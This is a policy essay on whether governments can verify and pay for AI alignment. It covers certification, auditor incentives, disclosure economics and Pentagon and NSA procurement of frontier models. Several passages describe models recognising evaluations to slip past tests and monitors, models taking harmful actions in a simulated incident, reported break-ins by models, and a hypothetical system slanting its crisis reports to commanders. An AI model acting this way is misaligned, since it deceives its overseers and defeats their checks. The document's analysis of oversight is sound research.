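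The strength of such an argument depends on how independent its parts are. Suppose a dangerous system has a one in ten chance of passing the assessment and a one in ten chance of getting past the monitors. If the two are unrelated, it has a one in a hundred chance of getting past both. If the same skill at recognising scrutiny gets it past both, that chance could be as high as one in ten. The report's list of limitations includes the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes. It also includes a review of the risk assessment by Claude, whose mistakes may well resemble those of the models being assessed.

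The ratings rest partly on judgement as well as evidence. Mowshowitz calls them "a function of vibes", though he thinks they usually lead to good decisions and tentatively agrees that the misalignment risk from Mythos 5.2 is low. The ratings do at least change after bad news. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, raises the company's rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing the recent incidents.

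### Where the tests have worked

Tests have been most useful for finding bad systems, and developers have acted on the results. OpenAI, for example, withheld GPT-6.1 Astra from release because of what its tests found. A ministry can turn down a system that deceives its testers without settling whether any system is aligned.

Tests can also rank systems, at least once testers know what to look for. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5 also stood out on tests of the underlying habits, such as biased reasoning. If Anthropic had run these tests in June, it would probably have seen the problem before the release.

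An optimist can take this as a sign that alignment is an experience good after all. The models failed visibly, while the damage was still limited, and the failures led to better tests and apparently to better models. Anthropic also found some evidence that more alignment training reduces biased reasoning on a test it had not used in training.

It is unclear how far the improvement extends. In the simulated incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was a simulation. Anthropic is therefore cautious about what the 30 per cent means. The newer models might stop if they believed the harm was real, or they might talk themselves into the same mistake as Mythos 5.

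## Certification, disclosure and outside audit

A developer usually sees its test results before any ministry does and can choose which to publish. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each explained why sellers might voluntarily reveal nearly everything. If a seller can prove quality cheaply, buyers treat silence as a sign of low quality, so every seller except the worst prefers to disclose.

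Suppose five developers have systems worth 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 to a ministry, and each can prove its system's value at no cost. If nobody discloses, the ministry pays the average, 60. The developers of the two best systems can get more by proving their systems' value, so they do. The other three systems are worth 40 on average, so the developer whose system is worth 60 discloses too. The remaining two are worth 30 on average, so the developer whose system is worth 40 also discloses. The ministry can then infer that the last silent developer has the system worth 20.

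Economists call this unravelling. In Akerlof's market a low average price makes the best sellers leave, whereas here it makes them bring proof.

### Why disclosure stalls

Now suppose proof costs 25. The developer with the best system still discloses, because it keeps 75 after paying for proof, which is more than the 60 it would get if no one disclosed. The other four systems are worth 50 on average, so the developer whose system is worth 80 also discloses and keeps 55. The remaining three systems average 40. The developer whose system is worth 60 would keep only 35 after paying for proof, so it stays silent and sells for 40.

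Disclosure can cost a developer much more than the tester's fee. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, point out that a developer who documents a system's weaknesses gives a list of them to regulators, competitors and people who might sue. A rival that publishes little avoids this. Sellers can also disclose selectively. *When Life Gives You AI* mentions delaying or burying bad news, and publicising a good benchmark score while leaving out safety risks.

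Zhang and colleagues describe research by Michael Fishman and Kathleen Hagerty (2003), who showed that voluntary disclosure can also fail when some customers don't understand it, and that making it compulsory can then leave people better off. In the example, a ministry that could not follow the proof would pay 60 for every system, so no developer would bother to prove anything.

Alessandro Lizzeri (1999) studied how certifiers can make large profits by revealing only coarse information. Suppose a certifier gives all five systems the same certificate, and the ministry assumes any system without one is worth 20. A system with the certificate sells for 60, so each developer will pay up to 40 for it. The certifier collects 200, and the ministry learns nothing from the certificates. If the certifier revealed each system's exact value and charged everyone the same fee, it could collect at most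 90, by charging 30 to the three best developers.

All of this assumes that sellers can prove their claims. No developer can yet prove that its system is aligned, so a ministry can infer little from the lack of proof. Unravelling is more likely for narrower facts, such as how much a model's behaviour changes when its inputs look like a test. If several developers published that figure, a ministry could reasonably take a rival's silence as a sign that its figure was worse.

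Evidence from other markets suggests that disclosure can work. *When Life Gives You AI* cites research in which prominent hygiene grades improved restaurants' practices and drew customers to those with better grades. Public report cards also changed how healthcare providers behaved, but some became choosier about their patients. According to the paper, most of this evidence comes from experience goods that are fairly simple to regulate.

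### The quality trap in numbers

In the model of Zhang and colleagues, two AI firms can fall into a quality trap, both supplying an unreliable model, because too few users can read a truthful certificate. A firm with a reliable model can reach more users by buying more certification before both firms set their prices. Buying an amount $x$ of certification raises the share of users who understand it to

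$$\lambda(x) = \lambda_0 + \rho x, \quad \text{at a cost of } \tfrac{k}{2}x^2,$$

where $\lambda_0$ is the share who would understand it anyway, $\rho$ measures how well certification reaches people, and $k$ how expensive it is. Because the cost rises with the square of $x$, each additional reader costs more to reach than the last.

Take the earlier invented numbers, with reliability worth 10 to each user and the slower service a nuisance of 2. Suppose the reliable model also costs 2 more per user to run, and that four users in ten can read the certificate. For simplicity, the firm cannot raise that share. The advantage that users see is on average

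$$0.4 \times 10 - 2 = 2.$$

A firm with the reliable model can therefore charge 2 more, which exactly covers the extra running cost. It keeps half the market and makes the same profit as before, so if developing the model costs anything, both firms stay with the unreliable one.

Yet each person who used the reliable model would bring a gain of $10 - 2 - 2 = 6$. If half the users in the market chose it, the gain would average 3 per user across the whole market, so society would be better off with one reliable supplier as long as development cost less than that. The firms are in the quality trap at any development cost between 0 and 3 per user.

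Zhang and colleagues compare three remedies. Suppose developing the reliable model costs 1 per user in the market, and each firm earns 2 while both sell unreliable models. If better certification raised the share of readers to 70 per cent, a firm with the reliable model would earn about 3.1, or 2.1 after paying for development, so one firm would build it. The other would keep selling the cheap model to people who prefer it.

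A minimum standard that bans the unreliable model makes both firms pay for development. Society gains $6 - 2 = 4$. But if reliability were worth only 5, as it might be to people who use AI for casual drafting, the same standard would leave society worse off by 1.

Liability works even if no more users learn to read a certificate. If expected penalties per user were 3 higher for the unreliable model than for the reliable one, one firm would build the reliable model, and if they were 4 higher, both firms would.

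Because of these differences, Zhang and colleagues say the three policies are not interchangeable. Each also faces an obstacle when applied to alignment. Truthful certificates and enforceable minimum standards require a way to tell aligned systems from merely obedient ones, and liability for a catastrophe is limited by what the developer can pay.

Zhang and colleagues also suggest combining policies, for example by reducing the liability of providers that pass an audit. This makes sense if the audit measures the quality that matters. If it doesn't, a developer that passes has less reason to be careful, even though the audit hasn't verified that quality.

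### Whether a state can read the certificate

A state can employ experts to read a certificate, so the assumption that most buyers can't read one seems to fit states poorly. The UK AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has substantially less. But most governments have trouble hiring and keeping such experts, and Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on independent safety evaluation of the most advanced AI.

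Being a professional buyer evidently doesn't guarantee expertise in responsible AI. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of 56 people working in venture capital. Of these, 73 per cent agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 27 per cent felt they had in-house expertise on the subject.

A ministry that employs experts also has to act on their advice. Suppose its experts understand every certificate but decide only four tenders in ten, while price and delivery date decide the rest. A developer planning its next system can then expect roughly the same reward for quality as in the example where four users in ten could read the certificate. Zhang and colleagues observe that in organisations the buyer, the user and the person harmed by a mistake are often different people. In a ministry they might be a procurement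 official, a staff officer and a soldier.

For a well-staffed state, though, the harder assumption to accept is that certificates are truthful. An expert who read a certificate of alignment closely would mostly learn how little the certifier had been able to establish, so a ministry that understood the certificate better might be willing to pay less for it.

### An experiment with honest labels

*When Life Gives You AI* tested how ordinary people use labels that are honest but incomplete. The 330 participants judged whether skin images showed cancer, whether a lender should approve a loan, and whether hotel reviews were genuine, with ten rounds of each task. In each round they could decide for themselves or hand the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems. The design assumed that good systems were right 90 per cent of the time, lemons 15 per cent and unaided people about 55 per cent.

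Three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons. The pool changed after each round, so nobody could find a good system and stick with it. Some participants saw only the systems' names, while others also saw an accuracy score, which was high for every good system and for a third of the lemons.

A good system was therefore three times as likely as a lemon to get a high score, but the score's usefulness depended on how many lemons were in the market. With three lemons, one in eight high-scoring systems was a lemon. With six, it was one in three, and with nine, it was three in four. In the market with nine lemons, a participant who picked a high-scoring system at random would be right only about a third of the time, and would do better without AI.

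The accuracy scores did not change how often people used AI, but did help them choose. Each correct answer earned 30 coins, so a perfect score on one task was worth 300. Seeing the scores raised average earnings per task by about 36 coins with three lemons and 24 with six. With nine, the gain was 8 coins and not statistically significant.

Participants without scores learned little about how common lemons were, although they found out after every decision whether it was right. They used AI too little when lemons were rare and too much when lemons were common.

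Thirty of the participants served as a benchmark. They faced nine lemons and one good system, and saw a rating of each system's data quality that let them identify the good one with certainty. They still handed over only 57.7 per cent of their decisions, which cost them 147 coins on average, or nearly a fifth of the expected earnings from always using the good system. Possible reasons, according to the paper, are overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust.

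The experiment measured accuracy, not alignment, as the paper acknowledges. Its participants also got immediate feedback, unlike a ministry preparing for a crisis. Prices were fixed and no real sellers chose what quality to supply, so the results show how labels affect buyers but not whether labels make developers more careful. The arithmetic of the accuracy score still applies to alignment certificates. The same honest certificate is worth less to a ministry if most systems on offer are misaligned, and a ministry doesn't know how many are.

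### The auditors of the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI company signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. A company sets up controls to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team checks that the controls work, an independent outsider assesses whether they do, and a board committee oversees everyone involved.

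*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as saying that the companies would hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. An auditor could therefore start work a month before the company has settled the standards for the controls the auditor is supposed to assess.

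Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. The list of commitments Stan reproduces also does not specify who pays the auditor or what the auditor may see.

Even so, the accord asks for more outside scrutiny than many countries' rules do. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined 136 provisions and found that 90 provide for self-assessment, while 30 allow assessment by an independent third party. Some provisions offer a choice between the two and count toward both totals.

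### A certificate of process and a certificate of alignment

An auditor under the accord assesses whether a company's controls work. Suppose a developer logs everything its system does, alerts an engineer when the system breaks a rule, and can halt it within a minute. The auditor triggers some test alerts, sees engineers respond, and truthfully reports that the controls work. This developer could still be the second company from the ministry's trials, whose system will slant its reports in a crisis. The system has broken no rule so far, so it has triggered no real alerts.

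The same limit applies to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that a certificate under this standard is evidence of how an organisation governs its systems. To find out whether a particular system kept to its mandate, an auditor has to examine that system's conduct separately.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues want certification to also cover outcomes. They argue that a car buyer relies on how the car performs as well as on how the factory built it. They compared ten existing instruments, including laws, standards and benchmarks, and found that none requires evidence that a system benefits the people it serves. They also worry that companies aim only to meet minimum standards.

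Outcome certificates would be an improvement for qualities that show up in use. But the buyer has already observed the system's outcomes in ordinary service, and a good record there shows only that the system appears obedient. The two companies from the trials would receive the same outcome certificate as well as the same process certificate.

| Certificate | What the certifier examines | What it would establish about the two companies |
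|---|---|---|
| Process | Policies, records and controls | Both manage their systems properly |
| Outcome | How the systems behave in tests and in service | Both systems have followed orders so far |
| Alignment | Whatever determines how the systems would behave in a crisis | Only the first company's system would keep following orders |

Nobody can yet certify that a system is aligned. A process certificate is better evidence of how much work the developer did than of alignment, but it provides some evidence of alignment, because careful companies probably produce aligned systems more often. Suppose 90 per cent of developers with aligned systems could obtain a process certificate, and 80 per cent of developers with misaligned systems could too. A ministry that put the chance of alignment at 80 per cent would raise that estimate to about 82 per cent on seeing the certificate.

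Papakonstantinou and colleagues suggest learning from two existing schemes. One is SOC 2, a voluntary auditing standard for how companies protect customers' data, which became close to compulsory once large customers refused to buy from companies without it. A defence ministry, as a large customer, could do the same for AI audits by refusing to buy unaudited systems.

LEED, which rates green buildings, awards partial credit, so a building can earn a certificate without doing well on every criterion. This is reasonable for buildings, where saving water can make up for mediocre materials. It would be a bad way to certify an AI system for a ministry, because a system that would be disloyal in a crisis should fail however good its documentation is.

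### Who pays the auditor

Philanthropy and the AI companies themselves currently fund most organisations that assess AI, according to Brundage and colleagues. Auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they audit may come to favour those companies without noticing. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as a warning against auditors earning most of their income from a few large clients. An auditor specialising in the most advanced AI has only a handful of possible clients.

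This conflict of interest is worse in alignment than in accounting. Suppose an auditor expects to earn \$30 million from a developer over the coming years, and a critical report would raise the chance of losing the contract by 30 percentage points. A critical report then costs the auditor \$9 million on average. Suppose also that the auditor would lose \$100 million of other business if a lenient report turned out to be badly wrong.

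In accounting, missing money tends to be discovered. If the chance of exposure is 20 per cent, leniency costs the auditor \$20 million on average, and the auditor does better by reporting the problem. For a flaw in an AI system that appears only in a crisis, the chance of exposure might be 2 per cent, so leniency costs \$2 million on average and is cheaper than reporting the flaw. The ministry can't tell a rigorous audit from a lenient one even after relying on it, so the audit is itself a credence good.

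Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to having the developer pay the auditor. Insurers could pay, the industry could pay through a levy, or a regulator could run a common fund. They recommend none of these yet because there is little evidence about how well they work. The ministry could pay the auditor instead, which would remove the auditor's reason to please the developer. However, an official who had already chosen a system might, like the developer, prefer a clean report.

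A developer keeps some influence over its auditor even when someone else pays. The auditor needs the developer's cooperation to get access to the next model, and Brundage and colleagues warn that this dependence can discourage harsh findings. They propose standard contract terms, disclosure of financial ties, and cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors. They also want a body that supervises the auditors and can revoke their accreditation, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies.

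An auditor with no financial ties to the developer may still depend on its technology. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) points out that ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for organisations that certify AI management, covers their impartiality but leaves two gaps. The testers may use AI models from the same family as the one they are auditing, which could share its blind spots. The developer may also be able to rewrite the logs the testers rely on.

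### What the auditor can see

According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators can only send a model questions and read its answers. The one team that failed to find the planted objective in the auditing experiment by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues also had only this access. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to interview staff and to see much more, including the model's internal workings, records of its training, the company's allocation of computing power and its safety decisions.

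Developers have legitimate reasons to keep some of this secret, since a leak could help competitors or hostile states. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. A defence ministry already has secure rooms and staff with security clearances, so it may find this easier than a private auditor.

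Auditors also need continued access after the first audit, because developers change their systems constantly and an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding to lapse when those conditions change. A ministry that retrained its system on its own data, or gave it wider permissions, would need a new audit.

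Brundage and colleagues rank audits by four levels of assurance. The first level is the best current practice, but auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. They recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At that level, auditors see more private information and examine the company as a whole. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible.

At the fourth level, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the developer. They would catch a developer hiding a flaw it knew about, but not a flaw the developer itself had not noticed.

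## Whether governments pay too little for alignment

Even after a good audit, a ministry may doubt that a developer really did the alignment work it is charging for. Suppose a failure of the system would cost the ministry 100, and extra alignment work would cut the chance of failure from 20 to 5 per cent. The expected loss falls from 20 to 5, so the work is worth 15. But if the ministry gives only a 30 per cent chance that the developer really did it, it will pay at most

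$$0.3 \times (0.20 - 0.05) \times 100 = 4.5.$$

If the work costs 8, no developer will do it for the money. The ministry would have paid 8 for something worth 15, so the two sides together miss a gain of 7. To pay 8, the ministry would have to believe there was at least an 8/15 chance, or about 53 per cent, that the developer did the work.

If no developer did the work, a well-informed ministry would put the chance at zero and pay nothing for it. The 30 per cent figure is accurate if three developers in ten do the work anyway, out of conviction or because they fear the system. The ministry can't tell which three, so it pays all ten an extra 4.5. The three careful developers get 10.5 less than their work is worth, and the other seven get 4.5 for nothing. The ministry pays 45 in total and receives three lots of work worth 15 each, so on average it pays the right amount. The loss is the work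 that the other seven developers don't do, but would have done for 8 if the ministry could have seen it.

### Other reasons to pay 4.5

A state may also pay little for alignment because it cares little about the risk. A second ministry might count the loss as only 30, perhaps because most of the damage would fall on other countries. It would then value the same alignment work at $0.15 \times 30 = 4.5$, even if it were certain that the developer had done the work.

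The two ministries offer the same price, so an observer who sees only their contracts cannot tell them apart. Given conclusive proof that the developer did the work, the ministry that doubts would pay up to 15, while the one that cares little would still pay 4.5. The credence-good argument applies only to the doubting ministry, which values safety fully but underpays because it doubts the work was done.

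A third ministry might be sure that the developer did the work but think the work had only a 30 per cent chance of making a difference. If that estimate is right, the work is worth 4.5, and the ministry is right not to pay 8. An audit of the developer's effort would not change this ministry's offer either. Nobody knows how well current alignment methods would work in a crisis, so some apparent underpayment could be sound judgement.

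### Refusing to deploy at all

In the example, the ministry buys the system whether or not it trusts the developer. Some optimists reply that doubt about alignment could stop a state from deploying a powerful system. If the public, the legislature or a regulator won't accept a substantial chance of disaster, a developer that cannot show its system is aligned may be unable to sell it. The developer would then have a strong commercial reason to invest in alignment.

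Suppose the system is worth 50 to the ministry, apart from the risk of failure. While the ministry doubts that the developer did the extra work, it puts the chance of failure at 15.5 per cent and will pay up to 34.5. With proof that the developer did the work, it will pay up to 45, so proof is worth 10.5 to the developer. Suppose also that a law forbids the ministry to deploy any system with an estimated chance of failure above 10 per cent. A developer that has already built the system can then sell it for up to 45, but only with proof. Even if the developer puts the chance of such a law at only 50 per cent, proof is worth about 28 on average.

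This reply depends on someone less tolerant of risk than the ministry being able to veto the purchase. Without that veto, the ministry in the example would buy the system even if it knew the developer had skipped the work, because the expected benefit of 50 is greater than the expected loss of 20.

Optimists expect frightening incidents to produce that veto, much as governments moved within weeks from apparent indifference about Covid to lockdowns. They concede that the response may be crude. A crude veto might block aligned and misaligned systems alike, or let through whichever developer was more reassuring. Because it rewards proof, a developer gains nothing from alignment work it cannot prove it has done. A ban on deployment also might not stop the developer from using the system internally.

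Governments do sometimes refuse AI models. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has rejected or pulled back several models after scrutiny by the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence and code-breaking agency. The reasons are not public. If the government objected to what the models could do, such as breaking into networks, a developer could satisfy it by limiting those abilities without making the models any more aligned.

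### Inspection and visible signs of safety

A state can also try to remove its doubt by inspecting. In the example, each purchase offers a possible gain of 7, so an inspection that costs 20 is too expensive for one purchase but worthwhile if it settles the question for three. Large states buy many systems and can afford permanent staff to examine them. A state that distrusts every seller could build its own systems.

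The United States has set up much of this machinery. PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests* reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has completed more than 40 pre-deployment evaluations of models. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* explains that the act told the Pentagon to set up a team to assess AI models and develop a common framework for doing so. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) adds that the act calls for AI testing standards in the intelligence agencies, covering safety and trustworthiness as well as performance. But the policies address common uses such as machine translation and recognising objects in images. A linguist can check a translation afterwards, so those uses raise few of the difficulties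 of a system that might mislead its commanders in a crisis.

The claim that governments pay too little for alignment is therefore weaker the more reliably inspectors can tell whether the work was done and whether it succeeded. They are more likely to be able to tell whether it was done.

A state may also pay too much for signs of safety that it can see. Suppose a developer adds a feature that refuses dangerous requests and looks impressive in demonstrations. The feature costs 3 and lowers the chance of failure by one percentage point, so it is worth 1. If the ministry takes it as a sign of a careful developer and raises its estimate that the extra work was done from 30 to 60 per cent, its offer for that work rises from 4.5 to 9, and the developer has earned another 4.5 by spending 3. The developer still has no reason to do the extra work, because the ministry cannot see whether it was done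 and would pay 9 either way.

The ministry might eventually learn that careless developers add the feature too, but only if it discovered that they had skipped the hidden work. A government can therefore have a large safety budget and still pay too little for alignment, and the large budget could even be a symptom of that underpayment.

### How the Pentagon bought frontier AI

In July 2025, the Pentagon chose Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to develop AI agents for national security work and gave each a contract worth up to \$200 million. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) notes that xAI's chatbot, Grok, had recently made a series of racist and antisemitic comments after an update and called itself "MechaHitler".

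A buyer that couldn't tell the four companies apart, or didn't try, would be expected to set identical ceilings, but the ceilings are weak evidence that this happened. A ceiling only limits spending, so the Pentagon may spend much less than \$200 million with one company and all of it with another. Officials may also have set equal ceilings for convenience. Grok's comments, moreover, were public. If they had no effect on the award, the Pentagon gave little weight to a fault it could see, which is a different problem from being unable to see one.

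In December 2025, the Pentagon announced GenAI.mil, a platform meant to give AI models to more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Google's Gemini was the first model on it. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the other two models joined on 31 August 2026. All three had cleared Impact Level 5, a security standard for cloud services that handle sensitive unclassified data. Clearing it shows that a service protects the data people put into it, but is little evidence of whether the model tries to do what they intend.

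In May 2026, the Pentagon agreed with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks "for lawful operational use". The companies were SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Under that wording, the law, not the supplier, limits what the military does with the systems. The contracts may also contain terms about testing or alignment that officials have not described.

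*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, as saying that people working on Maven, a military data system from Palantir, liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Anthropic's models and found Grok much faster than both. His remarks suggest that users notice how much they like a model and how fast it is, both of which they can judge within days. This fits the prediction that competition rewards what the customer experiences, although Michael was commenting to reporters, not listing selection criteria.

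The same report describes another way to handle doubt, which is to limit what the system can do. An official complained that GenAI.mil could not build agents or work inside an email inbox, and said that 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home matched four hours' work on government systems. Ordinary computer security may explain those restrictions, but they also make hidden misalignment less dangerous. The state loses productivity in exchange for that protection, instead of paying a developer for alignment. The restrictions may not last, since the Senate Armed Services Committee wants the Pentagon to deploy AI agents across the department "at scale and speed".

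### The break with Anthropic

Anthropic is missing from the agreements of May 2026 because of a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on how its models could be used. The company wanted its contract to bar their use for mass surveillance of Americans and in fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being able to use the software for "all lawful purposes". In early 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered its staff to remove the company's products from national security systems.

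Anthropic sued, and in late August a federal district judge ruled that the Pentagon's actions were "illegal and baseless". But the Pentagon had also made the designation under a second law, and in September a challenge to that was still before the federal appeals court in Washington. By then, according to Michael, about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other suppliers.

The dispute was over terms that both sides could read before signing, which makes those terms a search quality. It was not about whether Claude, Anthropic's model, secretly pursued aims of its own. The episode therefore can't show that the Pentagon underpays for qualities it cannot verify.

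It does show that the Pentagon would accept considerable expense and disruption to get compliance it could see. Anthropic's models were already deeply integrated into military systems, and the department chose to replace them to avoid two restrictions. Other motives may have contributed, such as a wish to stop any supplier from dictating military policy. Michael also said it had been a mistake to rely on any single model.

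The Defense Department did not always put visible compliance first. The NSA, which is part of the department, kept using versions of Anthropic's advanced Mythos model on an experimental basis, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. It was testing the defences of American military networks and looking for weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. The agency evidently wanted the model's capabilities badly enough to keep using a supplier that the rest of the department was removing.

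On the strict definition, the ministry could even argue that it was choosing the better-aligned supplier, because it intended to use the software for any lawful purpose. But *Gillibrand Statement On Secretary Hegseth's Rejection Of AI Guardrails* (2026) questioned why the Pentagon wanted to deploy autonomous weapons with a model "neither designed nor ready" for them. If that was correct, the limit on weapons was partly an expert's warning that the product was not good enough for the job, and the customer overruled it.

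The dispute could also affect hidden quality indirectly. Suppose that 60 per cent of developers who insist on limits also do the extra alignment work, compared with 30 per cent of those who accept any lawful use. The expected value of the hidden work is 9 from the first group and 4.5 from the second. A ministry that turns away every developer who insists on limits therefore loses an average of 4.5 per purchase without noticing.

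It is uncertain whether developers that insist on limits also do more careful alignment work. OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's terms in May, but in September it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short in alignment tests. Other developers may still have concluded from Anthropic's treatment that visible restrictions lose contracts, while nothing comparable rewards alignment work that the Pentagon cannot see.

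Much of the response in Congress was also about how AI is used. In March, Senator Gillibrand and five other senators asked six AI companies which rules governed the Pentagon's use of their technology and what controls they had in case it misused their systems, according to her office's *Gillibrand, Colleagues Press For Answers On AI Companies’ Engagements With DOD* (2026). Her office's *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill* (2026) describes a June bill that would bar the Pentagon from using AI for nuclear targeting and launches, for domestic mass surveillance, or to build fully autonomous attack weapons. Such rules protect people from a government that misuses an obedient system, which is a separate danger from a system that only appears obedient.

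### The Banks and Gillibrand bill

The Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, which Banks and Gillibrand proposed in October 2026, comes closer to addressing hidden misalignment, though much of it is about spies and thieves. Vincent reports that it would apply to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth \$100 million or more, subject to further conditions. The four contracts of 2025 would pass that threshold if their ceilings count.

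The defence secretary would have 180 days to issue the regulations. Covered companies would then have to report concerning behaviour by their models, describe their security practices, say who has access to training and to model weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour), and disclose past theft or sabotage. They would also have to certify their information every 90 days.

A company would have to report a national security incident, such as the theft of model weights, within 72 hours of discovering it. It would have to report a material vulnerability or worrying conduct by a model within seven days of discovering that the issue was material.

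The seven-day clock starts only when the company has noticed the conduct and decided that it matters, so the company has some control over the deadline. One of the break-ins by Anthropic's models happened in January 2026, but staff didn't find it until August. If the bill had been law, the clock would not have started for about seven months, and the company would have missed no deadline. The duty might even give a company a reason to search less thoroughly, since it only has to report what it finds.

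In the example, the reports would mostly help the ministry estimate how often systems fail visibly. They would also help it a little in judging whether the developer did the extra work, because a company that certifies something false takes a legal risk. But the bill as reported does not set a price for that work or require anyone to buy it.

The bill was still a proposal in October 2026. Such measures could most obviously become law through the annual defence bill, and Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs* says Banks worked on a similar reporting duty there. On 6 October the House and Senate were still reconciling their versions of the defence bill, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). A week later, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and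 Burke, 2026) compared a version that the full House had passed with one that had passed only a Senate committee.

Other proposals for the same defence bill vary in what they would require. An amendment by Representative Ronny Jackson would have the Pentagon advise AI contractors on insider threats, but explicitly does not require them to adopt any safeguard (Jackson, 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). The Senate committee's version would write the Pentagon's review process for AI into law, with testing requirements, prohibited uses and a central record of incidents. A House subcommittee proposed a programme to report, track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the department, and to protect people who disclose them (*New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD*, 2026).

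The Pentagon could learn things from the incident programmes that its suppliers don't know or would prefer not to mention, because the reports would come from its own users. The programmes would work best for failures that users can recognise, since an officer who follows a subtly slanted report and never learns that it was slanted would not record an incident.

The Chamber, which represents American businesses, objects to another proposal in both versions. The proposal would presume that the government has broad rights to the technical data that contractors deliver, unless the contractor proves otherwise with "clear and convincing evidence". The Chamber's letter is about defence contracts in general, and it is unclear how far the rule would apply to an AI model that the developer runs on its own computers. Still, a developer that expects to give up secrets to a state may charge more or sell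 elsewhere.

### What the NSA tests for

The intelligence agencies have the strongest inspection powers. Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said at an industry event in 2026, "We want access to all the models." Defense One notes that access could range from using a model on the developer's own service to running a copy inside a government network.

An executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order ruled out compulsory licensing. The NSA's director decides which models qualify, using a classified test of hacking ability. A developer can decline to give access but cannot opt out of the test, and the government may not tell it the result (Breaking Defense, 2026).

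The agency may have more influence than "voluntary" suggests. VandeHei reports that it scrutinises unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". After Anthropic, OpenAI and Google reported unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption, the administration asked them to pause that work. It is unclear whether all three did.

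This is good evidence that a state is not a helpless consumer. But the test in the June order measures what a model can do. In the example, it would help the ministry decide whether a failure would cost 100 or 1,000, but not whether the chance of failure was 20 per cent or 5, because a model that is excellent at breaking into networks may or may not do so against its owner's wishes. Ability is also easier to measure than alignment, since a model that gets into a test network has shown that it can. The NSA may also run alignment tests and keep them secret.

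Secrecy also weakens the reward for careful developers. A developer that never learns its result does not know what to improve, and other buyers cannot pay more for a model because of a good result they never see. In June, Senator Budd wrote to ask about reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models (*CAISI Letter*, 2026). The reasons for secrecy are sound for some results, particularly details that would help an attacker, but they apply less to a finding that a model deceives its users.

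Even agencies of the same government may not share what they know. In April 2026, the NSA and the Commerce Department's testing centre had access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, but the agency responsible for protecting civilian networks did not, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). An official negotiating a contract may therefore be unsure about a system that another agency has already examined.

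### Excluding suppliers by country, and rules elsewhere

American law contains one clear case of a state giving something up because of a danger it may be unable to detect. The defence act for 2026 bars the Pentagon from acquiring or using AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek and from other companies or countries the act covers, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The defence secretary can grant exceptions for purposes such as research and counterterrorism.

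If inspectors could reliably find a loyalty planted in a model, the Pentagon could buy a cheap Chinese model, check it and use it. A ban by country of origin substitutes for that check. The ban suggests that a state will give up cheap models to avoid hidden disloyalty when it has a visible sign of the risk. But fear of leaked data or a wish to support American companies could also explain the ban, and country of origin does not show whether an American developer is careful.

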